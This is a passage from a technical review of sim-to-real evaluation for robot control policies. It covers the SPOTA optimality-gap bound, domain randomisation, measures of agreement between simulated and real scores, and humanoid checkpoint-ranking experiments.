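Anyone who knew the planet could set θ = x and stay on the ground. The best compromise is θ = 1.25 m, which gives a height of 11 m on Venus and 75 m on Mars, or 30.1 m on average.

If the optimiser has just one simulated planet, it chooses the perfect setting for that planet and predicts a height of zero. The prediction is 30.1 m better than any policy can achieve on average. More draws reduce the bias, which follows from the values above:

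| Simulators drawn | 1 | 2 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias (m) | 30.1 | 14.4 | 2.8 | 0.91 | 0.27 |

The paper reports 0.911 m for 30 simulators. The best policy for 30 draws appears to average 29.2 m but really averages 31.1 m, so its simulated score is about 1.8 m too good. Half of this difference is the bias, and the other half is the policy's own optimality gap.

Real training rarely finds even the best policy for its sample. The example represents this by adding a random error to θ, with a standard deviation of 15 cm. With 30 simulators, Muratore and colleagues report a true optimality gap of about 4.23 m and an estimated gap of 4.97 m. The estimate replaces both averages over the distribution with averages over a sample:

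estimated gap = max_π Ĵ_n(π) − Ĵ_n(π̂)

If the candidate did not train on these simulators, the estimate is too high by exactly b_n on average. The reported gaps differ by 0.74 m rather than 0.911 m because they come from 100 random repetitions, which give their difference a standard error of about 0.4 m.

The comparison must use simulators that the candidate was not optimised on. In the catapult example, a candidate optimised on 30 draws has an average true gap of about 4.5 m. The estimate averages 5.4 m on 30 new draws, which is a safe overestimate, but only 3.6 m on the original 30, because the candidate's own score is inflated there too.

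### The algorithm

Nobody can calculate the maximum over all policies in a robot simulator, so SPOTA approximates it by training *reference policies*. The settings below are from the 2019 version.

1. Draw a set of simulators, five in the first round, and train a candidate on them. Muratore and colleagues used PPO for 400 iterations and a network with two layers of 16 units.
2. Draw new simulators and train a reference policy on them, starting from the candidate's weights but with exploration reset. Do this 20 times with different simulators. In the first round, each reference gets one simulator.
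3. Run the candidate and each reference in that reference's simulators, using the same random seeds for both. Subtract the candidate's average return from the reference's. Each average came from 120 rollouts for one task and 50 for the other.
4. Correct any negative differences.
5. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the mean difference by bootstrapping.
6. Stop if the bound is no higher than a chosen threshold, β. Otherwise increase the number of simulators for the candidate and the references, and repeat.

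The comparison is designed to favour the references, which were trained in the test simulators, while the candidate was not. The shared seeds give both policies the same starting states and sensor noise.

A negative difference means that a reference did worse than the candidate even in a simulator it trained on. Training therefore failed to find the best policy for that simulator, because the best policy could not do worse than the candidate. The 2018 version replaces every negative difference with zero. The 2019 version first tests the other references in the same simulator and replaces the failed reference with one that beats the candidate. If none does, the difference becomes zero. For example, four differences of 12, −8, 5 and −3 have a mean of 1.5, which rises to 4.25 when the negative values become zero. The correction makes the estimate more cautious, but it cannot show how well a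 properly trained reference would have done.

The bootstrap resamples the recorded differences 1,000 times and calculates the mean each time. The bound is

upper bound = 2 × (mean difference) − (5th percentile of the resampled means)

If the mean difference is 40 and the 5th percentile is 33, the bound is 47. With a threshold of 50, training would stop.

Choosing the threshold means judging how much lost return is acceptable. In the 2018 experiments, it was 15% of the candidate's best return in any simulator. In the 2019 experiments, it was 50 for one task and 60 for the other, each about 6% of the highest possible discounted return.

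### Balancing experiments in simulation and on hardware

In 2018, Muratore and colleagues tested SPOTA only in simulation, on a robot arm that had to keep a ball at the centre of a plate. The final bound on the optimality gap was 55.34. When tests varied the ball's centre of mass, its rolling friction and the action delay, the policy kept its performance over a wider range of conditions than one trained on a single simulator. It still failed on very slippery plates with long delays, and when both kinds of friction were so high that its small tilts of the plate did not set the ball rolling.

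They also moved policies from the Vortex physics engine to Bullet. The SPOTA policy lost less performance than the policy trained without randomisation. But they point out that changing the engine breaks an assumption behind the bound, because the two engines process friction differently and the new simulator does not come from the training distribution.

The 2019 hardware tests used a ball balancer, which tilts a plate with two motors to bring a ball to its centre, and a cart-pole, which moves a cart along a rail to keep a pole upright. Training varied about 20 of the ball balancer's physical properties, including the ball's mass, the efficiency of the motors and a delay of up to 60 milliseconds. The tests compared SPOTA with plain PPO, trained on the manufacturer's nominal values, and with EPOpt, which also randomises the simulator but concentrates on the rollouts with the lowest returns.

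| | Ball balancer | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping threshold | 50 | 60 |
| Final upper bound on the gap | 46.42 | 55.14 |
| Real rollouts per policy | 40, from 8 starting positions | 10, from 1 starting position |
| Result for policies trained on one nominal model | Failed in all but 2 trials | Failed in every trial |
| Result for policies trained with randomisation | Succeeded in most cases | Succeeded in most cases |

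The nominal policies had solved both tasks in simulation, so this is good evidence that randomisation helped on these machines. It is not evidence for the stopping rule, because EPOpt had no such rule and its policies usually transferred as well.

Muratore and colleagues did not test whether a smaller bound predicts better real performance. That would require running the candidates from several rounds on the robot, including those with bounds above the threshold, and comparing their bounds with their real returns. Comparing the two final bounds wouldn't test this, because they come from different tasks with different rewards.

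The published curve of the bound is also inconclusive. It falls over successive rounds in simulation, but it combines nine ball-balancer runs with different settings, because the method took too much computation to repeat the same settings. Part of the fall would occur even if the policy never improved, because giving the references more simulators lowers the estimated gap. Even a perfect candidate has an average estimated gap of b_n, which is 30.1 m for the catapult when each reference has one simulator. Adding simulators makes the bound a more accurate measure of the gap without changing the gap itself.

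### An average over simulators, not one robot

The bootstrap puts a confidence bound on the *mean* loss over all simulators. This is weaker than the guarantee the 2019 paper claims, that with a probability of about 95% the policy will lose no more than β in another simulator from the same distribution. The loss in a single simulator can be much larger than the mean. Suppose a policy loses 20 points in 90% of simulators and 300 points in the rest. Its mean loss is 48, below a threshold of 50, but on a robot that resembles one of the bad simulators it would lose six times the threshold.

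A policy with a small gap can also perform poorly, because π* has to be a compromise. In the catapult example, the best compromise has an optimality gap of zero and still sends its passenger 75 m into the air on Mars. The same can happen when a robot's physics vary so widely in training that no single policy handles them all well. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) reports that, in practice, excessive randomisation makes policies too conservative, and that robotics teams have moved towards measuring the robot's physical properties more carefully instead.

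### Weak reference policies

The estimate is only as good as the references. If s is the average amount by which they fall short of the best policy for their own simulators, then, before any correction of negative values,

average estimated gap = gap(π̂) + b_n − s

The estimate does not fall below the true gap as long as s is smaller than the bias. Adding simulators reduces the bias, so later rounds require better-trained references.

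Muratore and colleagues say the method's most notable limitation is its dependence on the optimiser solving the task reliably. Starting every reference from the candidate makes the problem worse. If PPO has produced a policy that balances the ball clumsily, the references start with the same technique, and further training may never produce a better one. The estimated gap is then small because all the policies are equally poor. The researchers found that negative differences became more common in later rounds. They attribute this to the candidate and references becoming more alike as the number of simulators grows, but it could also happen if the references increasingly failed to improve.

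One check is to train a few references from random weights. Another, which the paper suggests, is to calculate them with classical control theory, for example as a linear-quadratic regulator. This requires equations for the machine and a particular form of reward, so it would suit the cart-pole better than a walking robot on rough ground.

### Repeated checks

SPOTA calculates a new 95% upper bound on the optimality gap in every round and stops training the first time the bound falls below a threshold. Each round is another chance for this to happen by luck. If the true gap stayed just above the threshold for five independent rounds, the chance of stopping wrongly in one of them could reach about 23%.

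Bayraksan and Morton warned in their 2009 tutorial that repeated testing of a stopping criterion had received little attention. An earlier paper, *Stopping Rules for a Class of Sampling-Based Stochastic Programming Algorithms*, had given rules for choosing sample sizes and stopping that keep the confidence interval valid for large samples. *A Sequential Sampling Procedure for Stochastic Programming* (Bayraksan and Morton, 2011) developed a procedure that increases the sample until the estimated gap is small. Under stated conditions, the procedure is certain to stop, and the final solution has a small gap with a probability chosen in advance. SPOTA has no comparable correction for repeated testing.

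When each reference policy has several simulators, the differences measured on them all depend on that policy, so they tend to be high or low together. SPOTA's bootstrap treats them as independent observations, which can make the bound too low. Resampling whole references, with all their simulators, would avoid this.

### Whether the real machine lies inside the distribution

Everything above concerns simulators drawn from one distribution. The bound applies to a robot only if that distribution covers the robot's behaviour, which Muratore and colleagues acknowledge nobody can guarantee for a physical system. For example, every policy lost more performance on their cart-pole than on their ball balancer. They attribute this to effects missing from the simulator, such as heavy wear on a plastic gear. The final bound could not reflect that wear, because the candidate and the references all trained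 without it.

*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) describes how inaccurate simulation parameters affect walking robots. If the simulated friction is too high, the policy learns to rely on grip the real floor does not provide. If the simulated payload is too light, the robot crouches too low and risks hitting its feet and straining its joints. The paper notes that return-based validation in simulation misses these failures. Comparing returns with those of reference policies would miss them too.

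Widening the distribution makes it more likely to include the real machine, but has drawbacks in theory as well as in practice. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves that, if the set of possible simulators is finite or sufficiently smooth, the loss from domain randomisation grows more slowly than the length of the task. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) notes that such bounds grow with N³·log N, where N is the number of candidate simulators, so doubling N makes them more than eight times as large. Before training begins, the 2025 paper's method instead fits the distribution to data recorded on the real system.

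### The cost, and what it adds for choosing checkpoints

Each round requires 21 training runs, one for the candidate and 20 for the references. In the first ball-balancer round, the published settings use about 20,000 full-length rollouts for the candidate and 80,000 for the references. The comparison takes another 4,800. Only a fifth of the training data is used to train the policy that will control the robot. Later rounds need more data because the number of simulators grows. The references can train in parallel, which saves time but not computation.

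Muratore and colleagues note that a single policy trained on all the data would probably be more robust, but nobody could then estimate the optimality gap. The method is therefore worth the extra computation only if an engineer needs that estimate. The computation is manageable for the small networks in these experiments, but it would be hard to justify for a policy that processes camera images.

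SPOTA trains each candidate for a fixed number of iterations and then determines whether to start another round with more simulators. It does not look for the best iteration within a run, so it does not address how an engineer should choose among 40 checkpoints from a single run.

An engineer could adapt this method by testing all 40 checkpoints in the same new simulators against the same references. The references' average score would then be the same for every checkpoint, so the checkpoint with the smallest estimated gap would be the one with the highest average return, unless the correction of negative differences changed the result. Ordinary validation in those simulators would give the same ranking without references. The references would still help the engineer estimate the room for improvement. If the checkpoints level off at 70 and well-trained references reach 72, there is little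 to gain from more training. If the references reach 95, the plateau probably reflects a problem with the training, or a need for different behaviour in different simulators.

### Successors and other routes to a guarantee

No papers from 2025 or 2026 appear to use SPOTA itself. In a 2021 review, Muratore and colleagues still list its bound as an indicator for stopping training, and contrast it with measures of transferability that need data from the real system. By then, their next method after SPOTA already used real data.

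That method is Bayesian Domain Randomization, or BayRn. In *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020) tested it on a swinging pendulum and a robot arm that catches a ball in a cup. BayRn trains a policy, measures its return on the real machine, uses the result to adjust the distribution of simulators, and trains again. It stops when the real return passes a success threshold or after a set number of rounds.

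The comparison used 20 trained policies per method, each run five times on the real machine. On the pendulum, the median policy trained with fixed randomisation passed the success threshold, but the results varied much more than with BayRn. Each fixed distribution was chosen at random within preset limits, so the wide spread suggests that real performance can depend heavily on the choice of distribution, which SPOTA takes as given.

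*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds the error in the dynamics instead of the loss in return. For every state and control input, it bounds how far the average behaviour of a noisy system can differ from a simpler model's prediction. The bound holds with a stated probability and becomes tighter with denser sampling. The method needs no near-optimal reference policies, but it does require samples from the noisy system.

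Tangri and Calliess (2026) address the problem of repeated checks most directly in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*. They note that domain randomisation does not guarantee safety at deployment. Their method, Dejavu, assumes that a safe policy is already running on the real system. Before a new policy trained in simulation replaces it, Dejavu reweights the safe policy's recorded data to estimate the harm the new policy would cause. It approves the new policy only if an upper confidence bound on that harm is below a set limit.

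The bound remains valid however often the engineer checks it as data arrive. To cover a long series of new policies, the method also divides the permitted probability of error among the tests. In the simplest scheme, the share for test k is 1/(k(k + 1)), and the shares add up to 1. With a total of 5%, the first test may use 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the third 0.42%. SPOTA could use the same schedule by raising its confidence level each round, though 20 differences are too few for a bootstrap to estimate such extreme levels well.

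Dejavu's guarantee does not depend on the simulator's accuracy, and a poor simulator only increases the amount of real data needed before a policy can pass. However, the new policy must choose actions similar enough to the old policy's for the recorded data to be informative. The guarantee also covers safety rather than the optimality gap, so a policy can pass and still be far from optimal. Khor and Weng, by contrast, leave training unchanged and focus on ranking the checkpoints of a run that has already converged.

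## How agreement between simulated and real scores is measured

An engineer might use simulated scores to predict the ranking of checkpoints on the real robot, the best checkpoint, the success rate, or the kind of perturbation that hurts performance most. A simulator can predict one of these well and another badly, so each needs its own measure.

### Right about one thing, wrong about another

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) tested eight versions of a vision-language-action model trained to imitate human demonstrations. The simulator, a video model that predicts what the robot's cameras will show, ranked the eight versions accurately but gave lower success rates than the real ones. A simulator can also estimate success rates closely but get the ranking wrong. If two checkpoints really succeed 80% and 78% of the time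 and the simulator gives 78% and 80%, each estimate is off by only two percentage points, but the order is reversed.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with a real robot arm on nine tabletop tasks. It uses five vision-language-action policies, also trained by imitation, and four kinds of perturbation. To show which kind hurts a policy most, the researchers rescale its success rate S_d under perturbation d:

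sensitivity = (S_high − S_d) / (S_high − S_low)

S_high and S_low are the policy's highest and lowest success rates across the perturbations. The most harmful perturbation therefore scores 1 and the least harmful scores 0. The table gives averages over the five policies for the real robot and two of the simulators.

| | Image quality and lighting | Object positions | Wording of instructions | Unfamiliar objects |
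|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |

When the instructions were reworded, VLA-Arena ranked the five policies in the same order as the real-robot tests. But changed positions were the most harmful perturbation in VLA-Arena, whereas on the real robot it was unfamiliar objects. REALM matched the real robot on the most harmful perturbation, but under changed images and lighting, its top policy was second best on the real robot. SIMPLER, the third simulator, had the same top policy as the real robot in that test but made more serious ranking errors lower down.

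Each policy had only about 45 real rollouts per kind of perturbation, so some of these disagreements may be due to chance. The rescaling also removes the size of the effect, so success rates of 80, 79, 78 and 77% give the same four sensitivities as 80, 60, 40 and 20%.

### Four measures on one table

Suppose an engineer saves five checkpoints from one run and tests each in simulation and on the robot. These success rates are invented.

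| Checkpoint | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Simulated success, S (%) | 20 | 45 | 70 | 74 | 78 |
| Real success, R (%) | 10 | 40 | 76 | 72 | 66 |

**Pearson correlation** measures how closely the points follow a straight line when real scores are plotted against simulated ones. With S̄ and R̄ for the two averages, it is

r = Σ(S_i − S̄)(R_i − R̄) / √( Σ(S_i − S̄)² · Σ(R_i − R̄)² )

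Here r = 2,642 / √(2,411 × 3,077) = 0.97. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, a study of robot navigation, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) call r the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient (SRCC). In other papers, SRCC often stands for Spearman's coefficient.

**Spearman rank correlation** uses only the two orderings. If d_i is the difference between a checkpoint's simulated and real ranks, and no scores are tied, then for n checkpoints

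ρ = 1 − 6·Σd_i² / (n(n² − 1))

E ranks first in simulation and third on the robot, and C does the reverse. The other three have the same rank in both, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 8)/120 = 0.6.

**Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV)** takes account of how much real performance is at stake in each ranking error. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, introduced it along with SIMPLER. For each pair of checkpoints, let

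V_ij = |R_i − R_j| if the simulator orders i and j wrongly, and 0 otherwise

Then take each checkpoint's largest violation and average them:

MMRV = (1/n) · Σ_i max_j V_ij

A and B have no violations. The largest violation is 10 points for C, 6 for D and 10 for E, so MMRV is 26/5 = 5.2 points, or 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1.

**Regret** is the real performance lost by deploying the checkpoint with the highest simulated score, here called k:

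regret = max_i R_i − R_k

E has the highest simulated score and C the highest real one, so the regret is 76 − 66 = 10 points.

A constant error in the simulated scores would not change any of the four measures, because none of them tests the absolute success rate. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which evaluates policies for a surgical robot, therefore also reports the *mean bias error*, the average of S_i − R_i. In the table, the mean bias error is 4.6 points, but the average size of the error is 7 points, because positive and negative errors partly cancel in the mean bias error.

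The measures give different results because they penalise different mistakes. Li and colleagues point out that Pearson correlation can penalise a simulator that ranks every policy correctly if the relationship between simulated and real scores is curved. Spearman correlation avoids this, but it penalises swapping two policies one point apart as much as swapping two that are 40 points apart. MMRV accounts for the size of the gap, but it cannot exceed the range of the real scores. If all the checkpoints succeed between 78% and 82% of the time, even an exactly reversed ranking has an MMRV of at most 0.04, so a low value is good evidence for the simulator only when the policies' real scores differ substantially.

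Regret is the most relevant measure for someone who will deploy the top checkpoint without further tests. Engineers who can try several checkpoints on the robot need *regret at k*, which Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) define in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* as the gap between the best policy overall and the best of the k policies with the highest estimated scores. In the table, regret at 2 is 4 points, because the shortlist contains D, and regret at 3 is zero. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses regret at k and rank correlation to judge whether a first round of scoring can produce a good shortlist for a second.

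Paine and colleagues also show why errors that differ between candidates matter. They estimated policies' returns from recorded data instead of a simulator. On some humanoid tasks, the algorithm whose policies had the highest estimates produced the worst policies, because its estimates were inflated more than the other algorithms'.

### Very different policies and late checkpoints

The Pearson correlation of 0.97 in the table comes mostly from A and B, which score much worse than the rest in both simulation and reality. Among C, D and E, the correlation is −0.99. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest simulated score gives a real score 10 points below the best, while choosing at random among these three gives one 4.7 points below on average. The simulated scores rise with every checkpoint, so they rank the checkpoints no better than the iteration number does.

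A simulator does not have to become less accurate for this to happen. Suppose its error for each policy is random, with a standard deviation of 8 points, and unrelated to the policy's true success rate. With exact measurements, the correlation would be

r = σ_true / √(σ_true² + 8²)

where σ_true is the standard deviation of the true success rates, in points. For very different policies, with σ_true = 25, the correlation is 0.95. For late checkpoints of one run, with σ_true = 2, it is 0.24. If all these quantities follow normal distributions, the simulator would order a random pair of the very different policies correctly 90% of the time, but a random pair of the late checkpoints only 58% of the time.

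This calculation may be too pessimistic for neighbouring checkpoints. They often produce similar movements, so the simulator's errors in their scores may be similar too, which would leave their order unchanged. But if the policy gradually learns to exploit a simulator error during training, the later checkpoints' scores are inflated the most, which can reverse the order, as it does for C, D and E. Real trials of checkpoints from the same run are needed to tell which effect is stronger.

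Li and colleagues' results for imitation-trained policies picking up a drinks can show a similar reversal. Across six policies, the Pearson correlation was 0.976 and MMRV was 0.031, but the simulator ranked the top three in exactly the reverse order. It scored a fully trained checkpoint above one from 15% of the way through the same training, although the fully trained one succeeded less often in real trials (85% against 92%). With only 75 real trials each, that difference could be due to chance. Even so, the high correlation gives little help in choosing between these two checkpoints, because it depends heavily on two much weaker policies that succeeded 13% and 29% of the time.

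Simulated scores can also be too close together to be useful. *PolaRiS* (2025) reports that nearly all of its imitation-trained policies scored between 90 and 95% in the simulated benchmark Libero, although their real performance ranged from poor to good. Choromanski and colleagues found policies harder to tell apart on unfamiliar objects, where every policy did badly. Engineers should therefore avoid validating with perturbations so weak that nearly every checkpoint succeeds or so strong that nearly every checkpoint fails.

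Combining several tasks can raise a correlation in a similar way. Suppose two policies succeed in the real world 90% and 80% of the time on an easy task, and 20% and 10% on a hard one. If the simulator swaps the two scores within each task, the Pearson correlation over all four results is still 0.96, because the simulated scores are still much higher on the easy task. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn from human demonstrations, calculates its Pearson and Spearman correlations over 16 pairs of method and task, but it calculates MMRV separately for each task, which would reveal such swaps.

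### The ceiling set by real-world noise

Even a perfect simulator will not correlate perfectly with real scores, because the real scores come from a limited number of trials. Let T be a policy's true success rate and R the rate measured over m real trials. Then

R = T + e

where e is a chance error with variance T(1 − T)/m. For a success rate of 80% and 20 trials, this variance is 0.8 × 0.2/20 = 0.008, which is a standard deviation of about 9 points.

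Now suppose the simulator gives the true rate exactly, so S = T for every policy. The error e is unrelated to T, so the covariance of S and R is just Var(T), while the variance of R is Var(T) + Var(e). The correlation is therefore

r = Var(T) / √( Var(T) · [Var(T) + Var(e)] ) = √( Var(T) / [Var(T) + Var(e)] )

The ceiling on the correlation is the square root of the share of measured variance that comes from true differences between policies. If the policies' true rates have a standard deviation of 0.05, the ceiling is √(0.0025/0.0105), or about 0.49, and if the standard deviation is 0.25, it is √(0.0625/0.0705), or about 0.94. The table gives the ceiling for other cases.

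| Standard deviation of true success rates | 20 real trials each | 50 real trials each | 200 real trials each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

These figures use the same noise level for every policy, that of a policy that succeeds 80% of the time. Letting the noise vary with the success rate raises the 0.94 only slightly, to about 0.96.

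A low correlation among late checkpoints is therefore weak evidence against a simulator. With a true standard deviation of 0.05 and 20 real trials per checkpoint, even a nearly perfect simulator would produce a measured correlation of about 0.45. Raising the ceiling on the correlation to 0.9 would take about 270 real trials per checkpoint. Noise in the simulated scores lowers the ceiling further, because it multiplies the correlation by a second square root of the same form. With 100 simulated rollouts per checkpoint, the ceiling falls from 0.49 to 0.38. This noise is easier to reduce, since simulated rollouts usually take much less work than real ones.

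*RoboWorld* (2026) found that the correlation between its simulator's results and a real-world leaderboard rose with the number of evaluation trials, reaching 0.989 for eight general-purpose robot policies trained by imitation. The paper attributes the rise to a wider range of scenes and tasks, but running more trials also reduces noise in the results, which would raise the correlation too.

Noise also inflates measured regret, because the highest of several measured real success rates tends to overstate that checkpoint's true rate. If five checkpoints each have a true success rate of 80% and get 20 real trials each, the measured regret averages about 10 points, even though the true regret is zero. Re-testing both the simulator's choice and the apparent best checkpoint in new real trials removes this selection bias.

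### Small numbers of policies

The ceiling applies to the correlation over many policies. With only a few, the measured value can be well above or below it by chance. Five policies can be ordered in 120 ways. One of these matches the real ordering exactly, and four others differ from it only by swapping two neighbours, which gives ρ = 0.9. A simulator that ordered the policies at random would therefore reach at least 0.9 in 5 of 120 cases (4.2%) and at least 0.6, the value in the invented table, in 21 of 120 (17.5%).

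The chance of a misleading result grows when researchers try several combinations. *A Practical Recipe* reports 11 rank correlations for its three simulators, and two of the correlations are 0.9 or higher. If the 11 orderings were random and independent, the chance of at least one correlation that high would be 37%. Random ordering is still unlikely to explain the results as a whole, because none of the 11 correlations is negative. But the correlations are too imprecise to establish which simulator is best for a particular perturbation.

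Pearson correlations are just as uncertain. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.9 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.99 with five policies, and from 0.53 to 0.98 with eight. In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) report an average Pearson correlation of 0.911 and an average MMRV of 0.018 over seven manipulation tasks. They tested five policies on four of the tasks and only three on the others. With three policies, unrelated scores have about a 14% chance of a correlation above 0.9. Averaging over seven tasks makes the result more convincing, but the policies come from different model families, so the result is evidence about comparing models, not about choosing a checkpoint from one run.

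### Tuning the simulator on the test policies

Researchers can also adjust a simulator until its scores agree with the real ones, then report the agreement for the same policies. This introduces selection bias, just as choosing among checkpoints does. Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations of simulator settings and raised the correlation between simulated and real success from 0.18 to 0.844. They used the same nine navigation policies to choose the settings and to calculate the correlation. If 22 settings produced unrelated random scores for nine policies, the highest correlation would typically be about 0.64.

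The bias in their result is probably smaller than this suggests, because similar settings give similar scores and one of the changes removed a known fault in the simulator. Still, the 0.844 measures the chosen settings' fit to those nine policies and doesn't establish how well they would predict the performance of a tenth. *A Practical Recipe* has a similar weakness. It compared different amounts of extra training in the simulator and found that ten demonstrations per task gave the best agreement, judged on the same five policies and the same real trials.

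One solution is to fit the simulator to physical measurements instead of policy scores. Li and colleagues, for example, adjusted their simulated arm's joint settings until its movements matched those recorded on the real arm. Another is to tune the simulator on one group of policies and measure agreement on a second group. For checkpoint selection, the second group should come from a separate training run, because neighbouring checkpoints from one run are too similar to provide an independent test.

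## Evidence from walking robots

Khor and Weng ran the most direct test of whether simulated scores can rank saved checkpoints. They trained a Unitree G1 humanoid twice in the simulator Isaac Gym, using a different random seed each time. They then scored policies from both runs in a second simulator, MuJoCo, and ran the same policies on the real robot.

### Humanoid checkpoints ranked on hardware

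In the first test, 13 policies stepped in place on an ordinary floor. In the second, five other policies walked over foam pads, baseballs and frisbees. The simulated version of the second test replaced these objects with forces of up to 20 newtons on the ankles and feet.

The score was the average reward per time step. The full reward favoured an upright torso, slow torso rotation, moderate joint positions and speeds, small hip angles and not falling. The stability reward kept only the two torso terms. The table gives the rank correlation between each predictor and performance on the robot. The last two rows use a correction explained in the next part.

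| Predictor | 13 policies, ordinary floor, full reward | 5 policies, rough surface, full reward | 5 policies, rough surface, stability reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Negative | – | – |
| Plain simulation | Below 0.25 | – | −0.3 |
| Simulation with a trained adversary | Below 0.25 | – | – |
| Simulation with pushes | – | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| Plain simulation, reweighted (best) | 0.55 | – | 0.3 |
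| Simulation with pushes, reweighted (best) | – | 1.0 | 0.9 |

On the ordinary floor, choosing the policy with the highest training reward would have been no better than chance, and choosing by MuJoCo score would have been little better. The sample is too small to show that simulation is useless, since a correlation of 0.25 among 13 policies has a 95% interval from about −0.35 to 0.70. The policies also came from two runs, so even a high correlation could have reflected a difference between the runs rather than an ability to rank checkpoints within a run.

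The rough-surface results changed completely with the reward, although the robots, the floor and the simulated pushes were the same. Khor and Weng attribute the perfect agreement to the full reward's balance of stability, efficiency and posture. Joint positions and speeds depend largely on the policy's own gait, which is probably much the same in simulation and reality. Torso wobble depends more on contact with the ground, which the simulator did not reproduce.

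The perfect match is stronger evidence than the negative result, which could easily be chance. A random ordering of five policies would match the real ranking exactly only once in 120 times, but would have a rank correlation of −0.3 or lower with it about a third of the time.

### Reweighting the simulated states

Khor and Weng propose a correction for the fact that a policy spends its time in different states on the robot than in the simulator. If q(s) is the share of simulated time spent in state s, and ψ(s) is the reward there, the ordinary score is Σ q(s)·ψ(s). Their method looks for other shares, ρ(s), that make the average reward as low as possible:

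minimise Σ ρ(s)·ψ(s)

subject to Σ ρ(s) = 1, ρ(s) ≥ 0 and Σ ρ(s)²/q(s) − 1 ≤ k

The last condition limits how far the new shares can move from the simulated ones. Its left side is an upper bound on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It also makes the problem convex, so a solver can find the best answer. A larger k allows a more pessimistic score.

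When k is small, the solution is simple:

worst-case score = mean reward − √k × standard deviation of the reward

The method therefore penalises checkpoints whose reward fluctuates. With a larger k, it gives the best states no weight. A bound of 2.5 counts only the worst 29% of simulated time, and a bound of 6.0 only the worst 14%. This is much like taking the mean of the worst quarter of test conditions, except that it averages the worst instants.

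The highest correlations with the real rankings were 0.55 for the 13 policies, at k = 2.5, and 0.9 for the five on the rough surface, at k = 6.0. Khor and Weng tried different values of k and picked the best after comparing the resulting rankings with the real ones, which an engineer who has not yet run any real trials cannot do. As k grows, the ranking shifts from one based on average reward to one based on the worst moments, and each change in the order is another chance to match the real one by luck. Even without allowing for this search, 0.55 is just short of the 0.56 needed for significance at the 5% level with 13 policies.

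More encouragingly, the reweighted scores ranked the policies at least as well as the plain scores did across the values of k tried. With simulated pushes and the stability reward, the correlation was always positive. A fair test would be to choose k using these policies and then apply it to a new training run.

### Problems with the theorem

Khor and Weng also present a theorem that the worst-case score is at least as likely as the plain simulated score to rank two policies correctly, for any k and any size of sim-to-real gap. None of the proof's three steps holds in general.

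The variance of the reward can rise under reweighting, contrary to the claim in the first step that it falls. If a policy fails 5% of the time in simulation and the method searches for the worst failure rate, a bound of k = 1.32 is enough to raise that rate to 30%. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is p(1 − p), so it rises from 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

The second step is the claim that a score with a smaller standard deviation has a smaller error, which does not follow from the inequality used to support it. In that inequality, the error is at most some constant times the standard deviation, so a smaller standard deviation lowers the upper bound on the error but not necessarily the error itself. One score might have an upper bound of 10 points and an error of 2, while another has an upper bound of 6 and an error of 5.

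The third step of the proof is that the difference between the two reweighted scores is more likely to have the right sign because it varies less around its average. That does not follow if reweighting has also moved the average towards zero or past it.

The theorem is false as stated. Suppose that in simulation, checkpoint A has a mean reward of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and checkpoint B has a mean of 0.82 with a standard deviation of 0.20. If the simulator is perfect, B is better, and the plain scores correctly rank it first. With k = 0.25, and no reward more than two standard deviations above the mean, the worst-case scores are 0.775 for A and 0.72 for B, so reweighting wrongly ranks A first.

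The case for the method therefore depends on the experiments. It may still be a sensible rule of thumb, because if a robot meets difficult states more often in the real world than in the simulator, a checkpoint that performs badly in those states could lose more performance. Khor and Weng note, however, that the reweighted distribution is not necessarily closer to the real one.

### Simulated pushes and real ground

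Khor and Weng plotted the movement of the left hip over ten seconds and found that simulated pushes drove the joints through a much wider and less regular range of states than the real rough surface did. They say this is why undisturbed simulation predicts the rough-surface results better than simulation with pushes. Although the plots support a difference between the two disturbances, the correlations do not show that undisturbed simulation predicts better, because both predictors scored −0.3 before reweighting and simulation with pushes did better afterwards.

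The difference arises because a simulated push is applied regardless of what the robot is doing, even when the foot is in the air, whereas real ground acts on a walking robot only through its feet. The force from the ground depends on where and how hard each foot lands. A foam pad gives way under the foot, and a frisbee reduces grip instead of adding a force. Cha and colleagues rearrange a robot's equations of motion so that any change in the ground or the motors appears as an extra torque at the joints. Unlike a random push, this torque depends on the robot's state.

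Their hardware trials with the TOCABI humanoid show that how well simulation predicts real performance can depend on the test. On a gym mat 6 centimetres thick, all the policies trained with state-dependent forces succeeded, some of those trained with random joint forces got across, and every domain-randomised policy fell. The MuJoCo test on soft, uneven ground had ranked the three methods in the same order. The Isaac Gym tests, which included random pushes, had also ranked state-dependent forces first, but had put domain randomisation ahead of random joint forces.

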